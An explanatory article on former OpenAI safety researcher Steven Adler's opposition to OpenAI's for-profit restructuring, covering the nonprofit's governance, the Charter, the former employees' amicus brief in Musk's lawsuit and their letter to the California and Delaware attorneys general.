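# Steven Adler's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

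## How OpenAI was governed, and what it proposed to change

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked for four years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2025 he opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. He did so in his own name and by signing both a joint brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and a joint letter to two state attorneys general. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the restructuring that the company completed on 28 October 2025, under which the nonprofit appoints and can replace the directors of the business, but investors now hold ordinary shares.

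### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. Its articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance anyone's private gain. By AGI, OpenAI means a system that works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Not for Private Gain (2025), the letter that Adler signed, says the founders chose a nonprofit because they worried about Google, which answered to shareholders and owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Building AGI was only a means to the charity's purpose, and the charity would consider its mission fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped someone else build AGI safely.

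OpenAI (2024) later recalled that donors had given it $137 million in cash, plus computing credits, but that by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion. To raise more, it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

OpenAI (2019) set out the terms when it announced the subsidiary that March. The company's first obligation was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of the principles by which OpenAI pursues its mission. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. This term appeared in a large purple box at the top of the papers. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and directors with stakes could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might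 conflict. Such conflicts were a real concern in 2019, when Reid Hoffman sat on the board and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later in 2019, was not part of the first round.

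Most investments never come close to a hundredfold return, so a cap at that level made sense only because OpenAI thought success would produce orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its backers. The cap was mainly a way to share that value, but OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also gives a safety reason for it. Without a cap, shareholders would have an incentive to pursue value without bound, and the company might release something catastrophically dangerous to get it. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because until an investor reaches the cap, another dollar of profit is worth exactly as much to that investor as it would be in any other company.

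Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and the contracts with investors put this into effect. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, though Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Fortune that OpenAI had the option to license even that technology but no obligation to. Microsoft had no right to AGI itself. Once AGI existed, the nonprofit would have had to use it in whatever way most benefited humanity. According to Not for Private Gain, that could have meant subsidizing access or even handing control to a government body.

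All of this depended on the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors, who were legally required to put its charitable purpose first, with the public as the beneficiary. Shareholders in an ordinary company can sue directors who neglect their duties, but the public at large cannot, so the law gives that job to state attorneys general. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets.

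### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, a year before it created the for-profit subsidiary. In the Charter, OpenAI declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

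The charter's most unusual clause is the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got nothing.

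This is an extraordinary promise for a commercial company, since keeping it would mean abandoning the product just as it was about to become most valuable. The promise is also loose, because the Charter names no outside judge of which projects count as value-aligned or how close they are to AGI, which leaves OpenAI to decide whether it has lost the race. A board that wanted to keep racing could cite another passage in the Charter, where OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

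The Charter had some force because the investors had agreed in writing that it came before their returns, and the board that would interpret it had no duty to make them money. Without those two things, the clause would be a statement of intent that management could revise. OpenAI later revised it, and the principles it published in April 2026 no longer contain the promise, Euronews (2026) reported.

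### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its board was considering turning the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would run and control OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

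A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its founding documents. This duty is more demanding than that of an ordinary corporation's directors but much less demanding than that of a charity's directors, who must put the public benefit first. Not for Private Gain points out that a PBC's directors owe the beneficiaries of its mission no enforceable duty. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and shareholders mostly have reason to want directors to favor profit.

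OpenAI argued that it had to change its structure to raise enough capital. Its estimate of $10 billion had turned out to be far too low, and the large technology companies were by then putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. OpenAI said investors were willing to back it, but at that scale they wanted conventional equity and a less unusual structure. The reasoning is straightforward if one accepts the Charter's view that OpenAI has to be at the frontier to do any good, because staying there takes enormous sums.

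OpenAI also complained that the old structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do anything except control the for-profit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

The need to raise money explains the switch to ordinary shares better than it explains the nonprofit's loss of control. Investors might well refuse a stake that had capped returns or paid nothing from AGI. But they might still buy ordinary shares in a company whose directors a charity appoints, and OpenAI eventually raised money on those terms. The December announcement did not separate the question of shares from the question of control. It also said little about what the nonprofit would give up, except that the PBC would "run and control" the business.

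OpenAI did not address several of the old safeguards. It did not mention the profit caps, but ordinary shares do not normally have them, and Fortune (2024) expected both the caps and the exception for AGI to be removed. Not for Private Gain cites press reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on the removal of the cap. OpenAI also did not say who would own AGI, which would belong to the PBC by default, or whether the PBC would honor the stop-and-assist commitment. After the matter was settled, Not for Private Gain's *November update* described the proposal as a typical PBC alongside a wholly separate nonprofit, with no explicit link between the nonprofit's work and AI safety.

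Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, raised a similar worry within a day or so of the announcement, in remarks collected in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He thought that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC could give the PBC too much room to become a "normal company". He thought the mission had to govern the company's own product decisions, including pricing and safety measures, and that charitable work funded by the proceeds would not be a substitute.

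### One decision under both arrangements

Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model, and its testers find that the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The testers want four more months to fix the problem. A rival is about to launch a comparable model, the sales department estimates that waiting would cost $2 billion, and the executives want to release now.

Under the structure of 2019 to 2025, executives ran the company day-to-day, but the nonprofit's board could overrule them. The board would have to decide whether releasing the model now would serve the mission, and could consider the $2 billion only so far as the money would help with that, for instance by paying for later research. Directors with a stake in the company would have to sit out the vote, since the investors' interests could plainly conflict with the mission. If the board chose to wait, the investors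 could hardly complain, because they had signed the page with the purple box. If it approved a release that clearly endangered the public, an attorney general could take the matter to court as a breach of the directors' duty.

Under the December 2024 plan, the PBC's board would have made the final decision in the same dispute. Its directors would have had to treat the $2 billion as important in its own right, alongside the risk to the public. A conscientious board might well have decided to wait, but the directors could also have released the model, and nobody acting for the public could have sued them over how they struck the balance. The nonprofit would have been one of several shareholders, busy with hospitals and schools, and its endowment would have depended on the company's share price. OpenAI had not said how it would divide the voting rights, which Brundage also criticized.

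The old structure did not guarantee cautious decisions. A board could sincerely conclude that falling behind a less careful rival was the greater danger, and the Charter's passage about the cutting edge would support that view. The directors also depended on the executives for much of what they knew, and an attorney general would probably learn of a bad release only afterward. Still, the old structure included a body that could say no on the public's behalf without having to justify the lost revenue to anyone, and the December plan did not.

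### Adler's work at OpenAI

Adler had worked on similar release decisions. He joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had about 180 people, to manage its product safety processes, he said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Within a week or so, a group of senior colleagues announced that they were leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. As Adler understood it (mostly at second hand, he stressed), they thought OpenAI had started selling AI before it could do so responsibly, though they did not object to selling AI in itself.

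Adler's first job at OpenAI was to decide which uses of its models the company would allow. At the time, it had no content policy and only a very inaccurate filter. He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before the model finished training until the first approvals for early use. After that he moved to the governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do seriously harmful things. His last projects there were on AI agents and "AGI readiness", and included research into "personhood credentials" (MATS, *Steven Adler*), which let people prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy.

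Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and announced his departure the following January in a post, calling the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He now researches and writes about AI safety independently. He and Page Hedley, another former OpenAI employee, also started Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that writes safety standards and, according to MINT Research (2026), takes no money from the leading AI labs.

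## Adler's case for keeping the nonprofit in control

Adler set out his own case against the December 2024 plan in an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He recorded it in April 2025, while the plan still stood, and the podcast released it on 8 May, three days after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The interview is his fullest known statement on the restructuring before October 2025. None of the twelve posts he published in his Substack newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, between April and mid-August focuses on the restructuring. The posts on X that Nolan reported in January are about the race toward AGI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in September, Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed how companies test their models.

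In the interview Adler stressed that he spoke only for himself, and he referred listeners to the former employees' brief for its legal claims.

### Who the company answers to

OpenAI usually replied to critics of the December plan that the nonprofit would survive and be very well funded. Adler thought this was "hiding the ball", because his concern was whether the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit. A charity could thrive in every other way and still have no say over OpenAI's next model.

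He then used OpenAI's own account of its work, which he paraphrased as building the most important technology since electricity. He asked a question he thought had an obvious answer: if that account is right, is humanity better served when the people governing the technology are legally accountable to humanity, or when they have a legal duty to protect shareholders?

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its public benefit as well as shareholders' interests, so Adler was not quite right to describe the alternative to nonprofit control as a company accountable "just to its shareholders". His description was more accurate about enforcement, which the plan left to shareholders.

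Directors with a duty to humanity could also disagree about what that duty requires. OpenAI argued that without restructuring to raise far more capital, it would lose to companies with no charitable purpose. A director who believed this could vote to give up control and sincerely think that humanity would be better off. In his comparison, Adler assumes that OpenAI would stay at the frontier under either arrangement, which OpenAI denied.

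### A promise with no obvious price

Adler also objected that OpenAI had promised nonprofit control and that people had relied on the promise, for instance when deciding whether to work there, as he had. When he applied, his interviewers asked which parts of the Charter drew him most and which he disagreed with. He talked about the stop-and-assist commitment, which he found inspiring. He took the Charter as a sincere statement of the organization's goals, though he said, "Maybe this was naive of me."

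Within days of Adler's arrival, the future founders of Anthropic left OpenAI. Others kept leaving for two or three months, and Adler recalled wondering how many more would go. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, concluded from their conversation that OpenAI's leadership had held the company together largely by reaffirming its nonprofit status and mission.

OpenAI's lawyers have used the same point. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 15 May, they quoted the former employees' brief as evidence that the company had guarded its mission. The brief called the nonprofit structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent".

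The reliance argument shows that OpenAI would have wronged people by breaking its word, but not that nonprofit control is good for the world. If the only harm were to disappointed employees, OpenAI could presumably compensate them. Adler next addressed whether any compensation could make up for harm to the mission.

Adler said he was not sure any reasonable price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. A higher valuation of its interest would let it do more good in areas like AI and education, or AI and science. But its purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and another $10 billion for schools would not let it hold back a dangerous model.

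In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and said it would have been irrelevant even if genuine, because the revised plan involved no change of control. On Adler's view, a higher bid would not have helped either, because the nonprofit should not have been selling.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the nonprofit's board would ever overrule the executives. If it wouldn't, tens of billions of dollars might do more for the mission than control, because a charity could use the money to pay for a great deal of independent safety research.

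### Did the nonprofit constrain anything?

Adler thought OpenAI's attempt to end the nonprofit's control showed that the nonprofit must have had some moderating influence on what the company did. If the nonprofit did not constrain the business, and nobody believed that it did, OpenAI would have had no reason to remove its control.

Adler allowed at the start that people might only believe the nonprofit was a constraint, but he concluded that it actually was one, which goes further than his premise. Investors had other reasons to dislike the old structure, which capped their returns and gave them an unfamiliar kind of stake. They could have wanted both changed even if the board had approved everything the executives proposed.

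Even a power that the board never uses can deter investors. If an investor sees a one-in-twenty chance that the board will someday block a product worth half the company, their stake is worth 2.5% less to them today.

OpenAI's lawyers described investors' objections in the letter to Bonta, a reply to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that was separate from the two appeals Adler signed. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because the existing structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". They added that those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to the structure. The lawyers did not give nonprofit oversight as a reason.

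Garrison Lovely, the journalist who first reported the letter, described the reason more loosely in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) as OpenAI's "unusual governance structure". He also thought the claim contradicted an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October round had been oversubscribed. He agreed that "contradicted" was too strong after a reader pointed out that a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors don't invest.

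Taken at face value, the letter counts against Adler, because OpenAI's lawyers blame the shares rather than the nonprofit. But by 15 May OpenAI had decided that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it wanted the attorney general to accept that arrangement. Its lawyers had a strong reason not to mention that investors might have preferred to remove the nonprofit.

There is some evidence that investors did object to nonprofit control. Lovely wrote that they had reportedly balked at it after November 2023, when the board fired Altman as chief executive. The board soon reinstated him, after virtually the whole staff had come out in his support. The episode is awkward for both sides because it showed that the board was willing to use its power but could not enforce its decision. Investors who had just watched the board dismiss the chief executive without warning probably remembered its willingness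 to act.

The May 2025 plan offers a rough test of whether investors objected mainly to the nonprofit's control, because it gave them ordinary shares but left the nonprofit in charge. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. The plan did not alarm SoftBank, which by Lovely's account had invested $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring fell through. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed".

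The simplest explanation is that investors had mostly cared about the shares. Lovely preferred the explanation that the nonprofit's control had become nominal. The PBC's directors would no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit, no matter who appointed them. SoftBank's remark fits both explanations.

OpenAI's own statements support Adler's inference better than the evidence from its investors does. In December 2024 the company complained that the old structure kept its board from directly considering the interests of those who financed the mission. In May its lawyers listed "accountability to investors and other stakeholders" among the advantages of the new structure. Both statements concern whom the directors answer to, rather than complicated paperwork or capped returns, and Adler said the dispute was about that question.

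So OpenAI saw the nonprofit's legal duty as a limit and wanted to loosen it. This does not show that the board had ever used its control to stop a release, and Adler gave no example of it doing so when he made the argument.

### What he saw inside the company

Adler also points to changes among the staff. When he joined, new employees heard during onboarding that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also had a product arm to raise money for the mission. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a large safety off-site by saying that OpenAI was not just a product company but also a research lab. The reversal astonished him. He asked who in the room had worked at OpenAI before it was a commercial business, and about four of the 60 or 70 people there had.

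This was a rough count from one event, recalled years later. It is also limited evidence, because any fast-growing company will have few veterans, and Adler himself, who joined after OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3, would not have counted as one. He called it understandable that the newer staff were a different group. People hired after 2020 may have cared about the mission as much as he did, though he thought the company should do more to teach them what was at stake.

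He also described a company in which employees knew less and less about each other's work. Even on the AGI readiness team, he sometimes found it hard to tell which models were coming and what they would be able to do. Staff could once raise concerns anonymously with colleagues and see what others thought, but that was no longer really an option. He therefore argued that outsiders should not take employees' silence as a sign that all is well, since most employees may not know whether it is.

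These observations suggest that neither the company's culture nor staff objections could reliably protect the mission, which makes a legal safeguard more important. They also raise doubts about nonprofit control, the safeguard Adler was defending, because if full-time safety staff could not easily find out what the company was building, a nonprofit's directors would have had at least as much trouble.

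### What he conceded

Labenz suggested that OpenAI could reasonably invoke the stop-and-assist commitment already, since AGI might well be less than two years away. Adler agreed that AGI could be imminent but defended the company, saying that another lab would have to be willing to merge or accept the help, and that OpenAI either could not act alone or had good reason not to.

Labenz replied that Google would happily buy OpenAI for $300 billion, but Adler was not sure. He would rather have fewer companies in the race, because each new one makes coordination harder and spreads safety researchers more thinly. But he understood why people would suspect that such a purchase was anticompetitive.

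Adler declined to guess at the motives of OpenAI's leaders, and he thought they were right that they could not coordinate effectively with other Western labs or with Chinese ones. He had felt competitive pressure in his own work on content policy. When a rival allowed some use of its models without a guardrail, OpenAI considered that in deciding whether to do the same. It reasoned that one more company would add little harm, but standards keep falling if every company reasons this way.

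Adler wanted the labs to admit, at least privately to governments, that they were stuck in a bad equilibrium, though he doubted that they would. Speaking first puts a lab at a disadvantage. A lab that publicly called for tighter controls on chip exports, for example, might lose the goodwill of Nvidia, which it relies on for future chips.

These concessions somewhat weaken his case for nonprofit control, because a charity's board faces the same competitors as any other board and could reasonably decide that holding back a model would make nobody safer.

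### Rules that do not depend on trust

Adler proposed regulation to address the competitive pressure. In a post on 16 April 2025, he suggested a legal "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models. In an interview released about three weeks later, he told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that takes its time over safety tests risks falling behind one that rushes. A legal minimum would remove that risk, and it could cover staff and computing power as well as time. He also wanted companies to do meaningful testing before using a new model internally for sensitive work, because otherwise delaying its public release might only hide the danger. He called the idea "far from a panacea".

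Something similar soon appeared in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

His post of 30 April, *Don't rely on a race to the top*, argues that competitive pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Anthropic had popularized the idea of such a race, in which a leading lab makes safety a selling point and so pushes its rivals to be safer. Adler accepted that this sometimes works, because customers complain about unreliable models and companies hurry to fix them. But Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example of the race to the top, and Meta took another 17 months to publish one. In the interview he added that a lab that is losing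 badly ought to drop out, but in practice is likely to become desperate and take bigger risks.

Adler also didn't think the public should rely on what companies say about themselves. He had looked into which labs had promised a specialized safety test, in which testers fine-tune a model for a dangerous task to see how capable it could become, and found that their practice did not always match their promises. He attributed this partly to confusion within large organizations rather than malice. He agreed with Brundage, his former boss, that society needs to be able to verify a company's safety practices even if it actively mistrusts the people in charge.

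Nonprofit control only partly meets that standard. It replaces trust in executives with a legal duty that an attorney general can enforce, but the public still has to trust a handful of directors, and the duty binds only one company. A testing rule would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, but it would cover only the dangers its drafters had thought of, while a board with a duty to humanity could hold back a model for reasons no regulator had foreseen.

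## The former employees' brief and the letter to the attorneys general

In April 2025 Adler joined two attempts to get OpenAI's duty to humanity enforced. On 11 April he and eleven other former employees asked a federal judge to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Within three weeks, the judge declined to accept it. On 23 April Adler and more than 30 others published a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan. The attorneys general had more power over OpenAI than the judge did, and fewer rules limited whom they could listen to.

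### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable mission he had paid for. By then he owned a rival lab, xAI. In the week the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down.

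The former employees were not parties to the case, so they needed the judge's permission to file an amicus brief, which gives a court information or arguments from outsiders. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them as Adler, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy.

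The twelve former employees mainly argued that OpenAI could not pursue its mission properly without nonprofit control. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reported that they said ending that control would "fundamentally violate" the mission, and that they recalled executives repeatedly stressing the structure's importance. They were well placed to say what executives had told them. But their accounts are weaker evidence that the executives were right, since executives can sincerely call a structure essential and later change their minds.

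The twelve also said that OpenAI had used the structure to recruit people who worried about safety. Some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Emails released in Musk's lawsuit also suggest this. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, said in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* that recruiting needs had driven the founders' reasoning. If she is right, OpenAI got much of the benefit of being a charity early on, when it was short of researchers, and wanted to leave just as the restrictions became burdensome.

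The brief's third claim concerned the stop-and-assist commitment. Under the December plan, the twelve argued, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to stop competing, because its shareholders would want it to race ahead, perhaps cutting corners on safety. The promise can do good before OpenAI has to keep it, but only if other labs believe it. Suppose a careful lab is six months ahead of OpenAI and wants to spend four months on safety tests. It has time for the tests if it expects OpenAI to stop and help, but it will probably cut them short if it expects OpenAI to race ahead.

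Rivals probably had little faith in the promise even in 2025, since OpenAI alone decided which projects qualified. The staff who had helped bring Altman back in 2023, many of whom held valuable equity, might well have resisted a board that wanted to hand their work to a competitor.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that xAI was also a PBC, as was Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The reply did not address the complaint about control. The comparison is fair on legal form, but neither company started as a charity. Not for Private Gain later accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. It objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had repeatedly benefited from its charitable structure.

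### Markov's declaration

Most of the headlines came from a separate three-page declaration by one signatory, Todor Markov. He wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about OpenAI requiring departing staff to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. The Decoder reported that Altman at first denied knowing about the agreements, but that documents with his signature later came to light. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important things too, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff and put no real check on the company.

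These accusations are Markov's, and the joint claims do not depend on them. Adler may not share them, since he declined to guess at the motives of OpenAI's leaders in his own interview.

The declaration is also in slight tension with the brief, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, the public would seem to lose little when the nonprofit gives up control. One possible answer comes from Markov, who told Obsolete that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. Even if nobody has used that legal power, a better board or an attorney general could still use it later.

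Markov had moved to Anthropic, which gives readers some reason to discount what he said about a competitor. But he told Goldman that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity. It is hard to say which interest was bigger, and Altman's signature on the documents is better evidence than either of them. Markov also said publicly that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that he wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

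### Why the judge refused the brief

On 1 May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the former employees permission to file their brief, in a footnote to her ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She wrote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to resolve.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks whether it describes a breach of the law. More facts supporting Musk could not change the answer, however damaging they were to OpenAI, and the employees had mostly offered facts, including their recollections of meetings and of what executives had said.

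A commenter on *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave another reason. Unless all the parties consent, courts normally accept an amicus brief only from someone with a distinctive legal perspective. The parties must present facts as evidence, and Musk could have asked the employees to provide that evidence.

Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had already filed a brief in the same case with the judge's permission. It had no inside knowledge of OpenAI and wrote about the public's interest in nonprofit control. It filed while the judge was deciding whether to block the restructuring, so its argument was directly relevant to her decision. The employees raised much the same question after she had ruled on it.

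Her refusal meant that she would not consider the employees' account in deciding the case, though she did not find that they were wrong. Their account would count at trial only if one of the parties put it into evidence.

### A verdict about dates

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had declined to block the restructuring before trial. For his claim to succeed, Musk had to show that his dealings with the other founders had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use his donations for a particular charitable purpose. She found his emails with them "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called the question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the claim to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose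 Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

The trial opened in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control. Musk wanted to remove Altman from the board, unwind the for-profit structure and have $150 billion in damages paid to charity, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

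On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk complained that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

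Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, wrote that the verdict was about "timing, not purpose". They also took it as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a charity's obligations.

Even a full verdict might not have settled the former employees' question, which was whether OpenAI's nonprofit could give up control of the business it had created to pursue its mission. The court had to decide whether Musk's dealings with the founders created a trust, and whether Altman and Brockman broke it. OpenAI could have beaten Musk on those issues and still been wrong that the nonprofit could give up control. The finding that Musk sued too late also doesn't answer the employees' objection, which they raised less than four months after OpenAI announced the December plan.

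Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, because the case had created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). That seems overstated, as a dismissal for lateness decides very little about what charities may do. In mid-June, his lawyers still intended to appeal, according to The Next Web (2026). Their prospects look poor, because the judge pointed out that the date was a question of fact, with substantial evidence behind the jury's answer, and appeals courts are reluctant to reopen such findings. Murray and Andhov expected any appeal to depend on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have understood that OpenAI had changed.

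### The letter to the attorneys general

Five of the twelve also signed the open letter: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry. So did Lessig. Ten former OpenAI employees signed in total, including Page Hedley, whose name comes first. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) puts the number at nine, apparently leaving Hedley out. The letter had far more outside support than the brief. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several professors of corporate law.

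The signatories listed six safeguards that the December plan put at risk. The plan would definitely end both the rule that profit comes second to the charitable purpose and the directors' duty to advance that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce. AGI would no longer belong to the nonprofit "by default", and the cap on investors' profits would reportedly disappear. The signatories marked the remaining two, a board with an independent majority and the stop-and-assist commitment, as "unknown". OpenAI could have kept the last four by writing them into the new company's documents or its contracts, but not the first two in a PBC that the nonprofit did not control.

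They also argued, as Adler did in his interview, that no price could make up for the loss of control, and cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case. The charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School wanted to sell its controlling stake in Hershey Foods, and the state's attorney general sued to stop it. The court found that even a premium for control would not be adequate compensation. The decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California, but the argument is arguably stronger for OpenAI, because control of a leading AI lab bears directly on whether AGI goes well, while a trust can run a school without owning a chocolate company.

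It was also unclear whether the nonprofit would be paid anything for its control of the company. The signatories pointed out that its new shares would only replace an economic interest that was already worth a great deal, and that the announcement included no valuation of that control.

OpenAI's best reply was that it had to restructure to keep up with its competitors. The signatories answered that this would help the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI building AGI first. In their view, OpenAI's duty to put humanity first was the main thing that set it apart from its rivals, and it was proposing to give up that duty. They doubted that its record showed humanity would be better off, citing reports that it had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and that it had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of future AI.

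In a footnote, the signatories anticipated the obvious objection that nonprofit control can't have been worth much, since all of this happened under it. They wrote that if a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the answer is to enforce it. This is legally reasonable, but it requires an enforcer who finds out in time and is willing to act.

The signatories asked the attorneys general to halt the plan and to put thirteen questions to OpenAI, including what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that these safeguards kept the company focused on its mission. They also wanted the attorneys general to preserve the safeguards, remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring, and make sure the board had its own staff, budget and expertise.

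The signatories wanted most directors to have no direct or indirect interest in the business. OpenAI had counted directors as independent if they held no equity in it, but Obsolete found that at least seven of its ten directors, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The chair, Bret Taylor, had founded a company that was an OpenAI customer, though he had promised to stay out of decisions where he had a conflict.

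OpenAI responded much as it had before, saying that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and again remarking that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic. Markov did work there, but he had not signed the letter. The group behind the letter pointed out that none of its former OpenAI employees worked at Anthropic.

### Why the attorneys general could act

The former employees believed that OpenAI had broken its word to them, but this gave them no general right to enforce the charity's purpose. The letter cites a 1991 Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which puts the burden of protecting a charity's beneficiaries on the attorney general. A California statute gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. In court, the employees could only support Musk's claim, which required him to prove that his donations had created a trust.

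The attorneys general did not have this problem. They could start from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which explicitly state its purpose. *Oberly* also holds that an action that clearly threatens a charity's purpose is beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. The attorneys general could also consider whatever the former employees told them without waiting for a lawsuit to reach the right stage.

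The attorneys general could also put pressure on OpenAI just by taking their time, whereas Musk had to win a trial. Goldman reported that OpenAI needed both states' approval for its plan and had to complete the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. "You can't hurry the attorneys general," Chan Loui told Obsolete. California requires notice of such a transaction but sets no deadline for the attorney general's decision.

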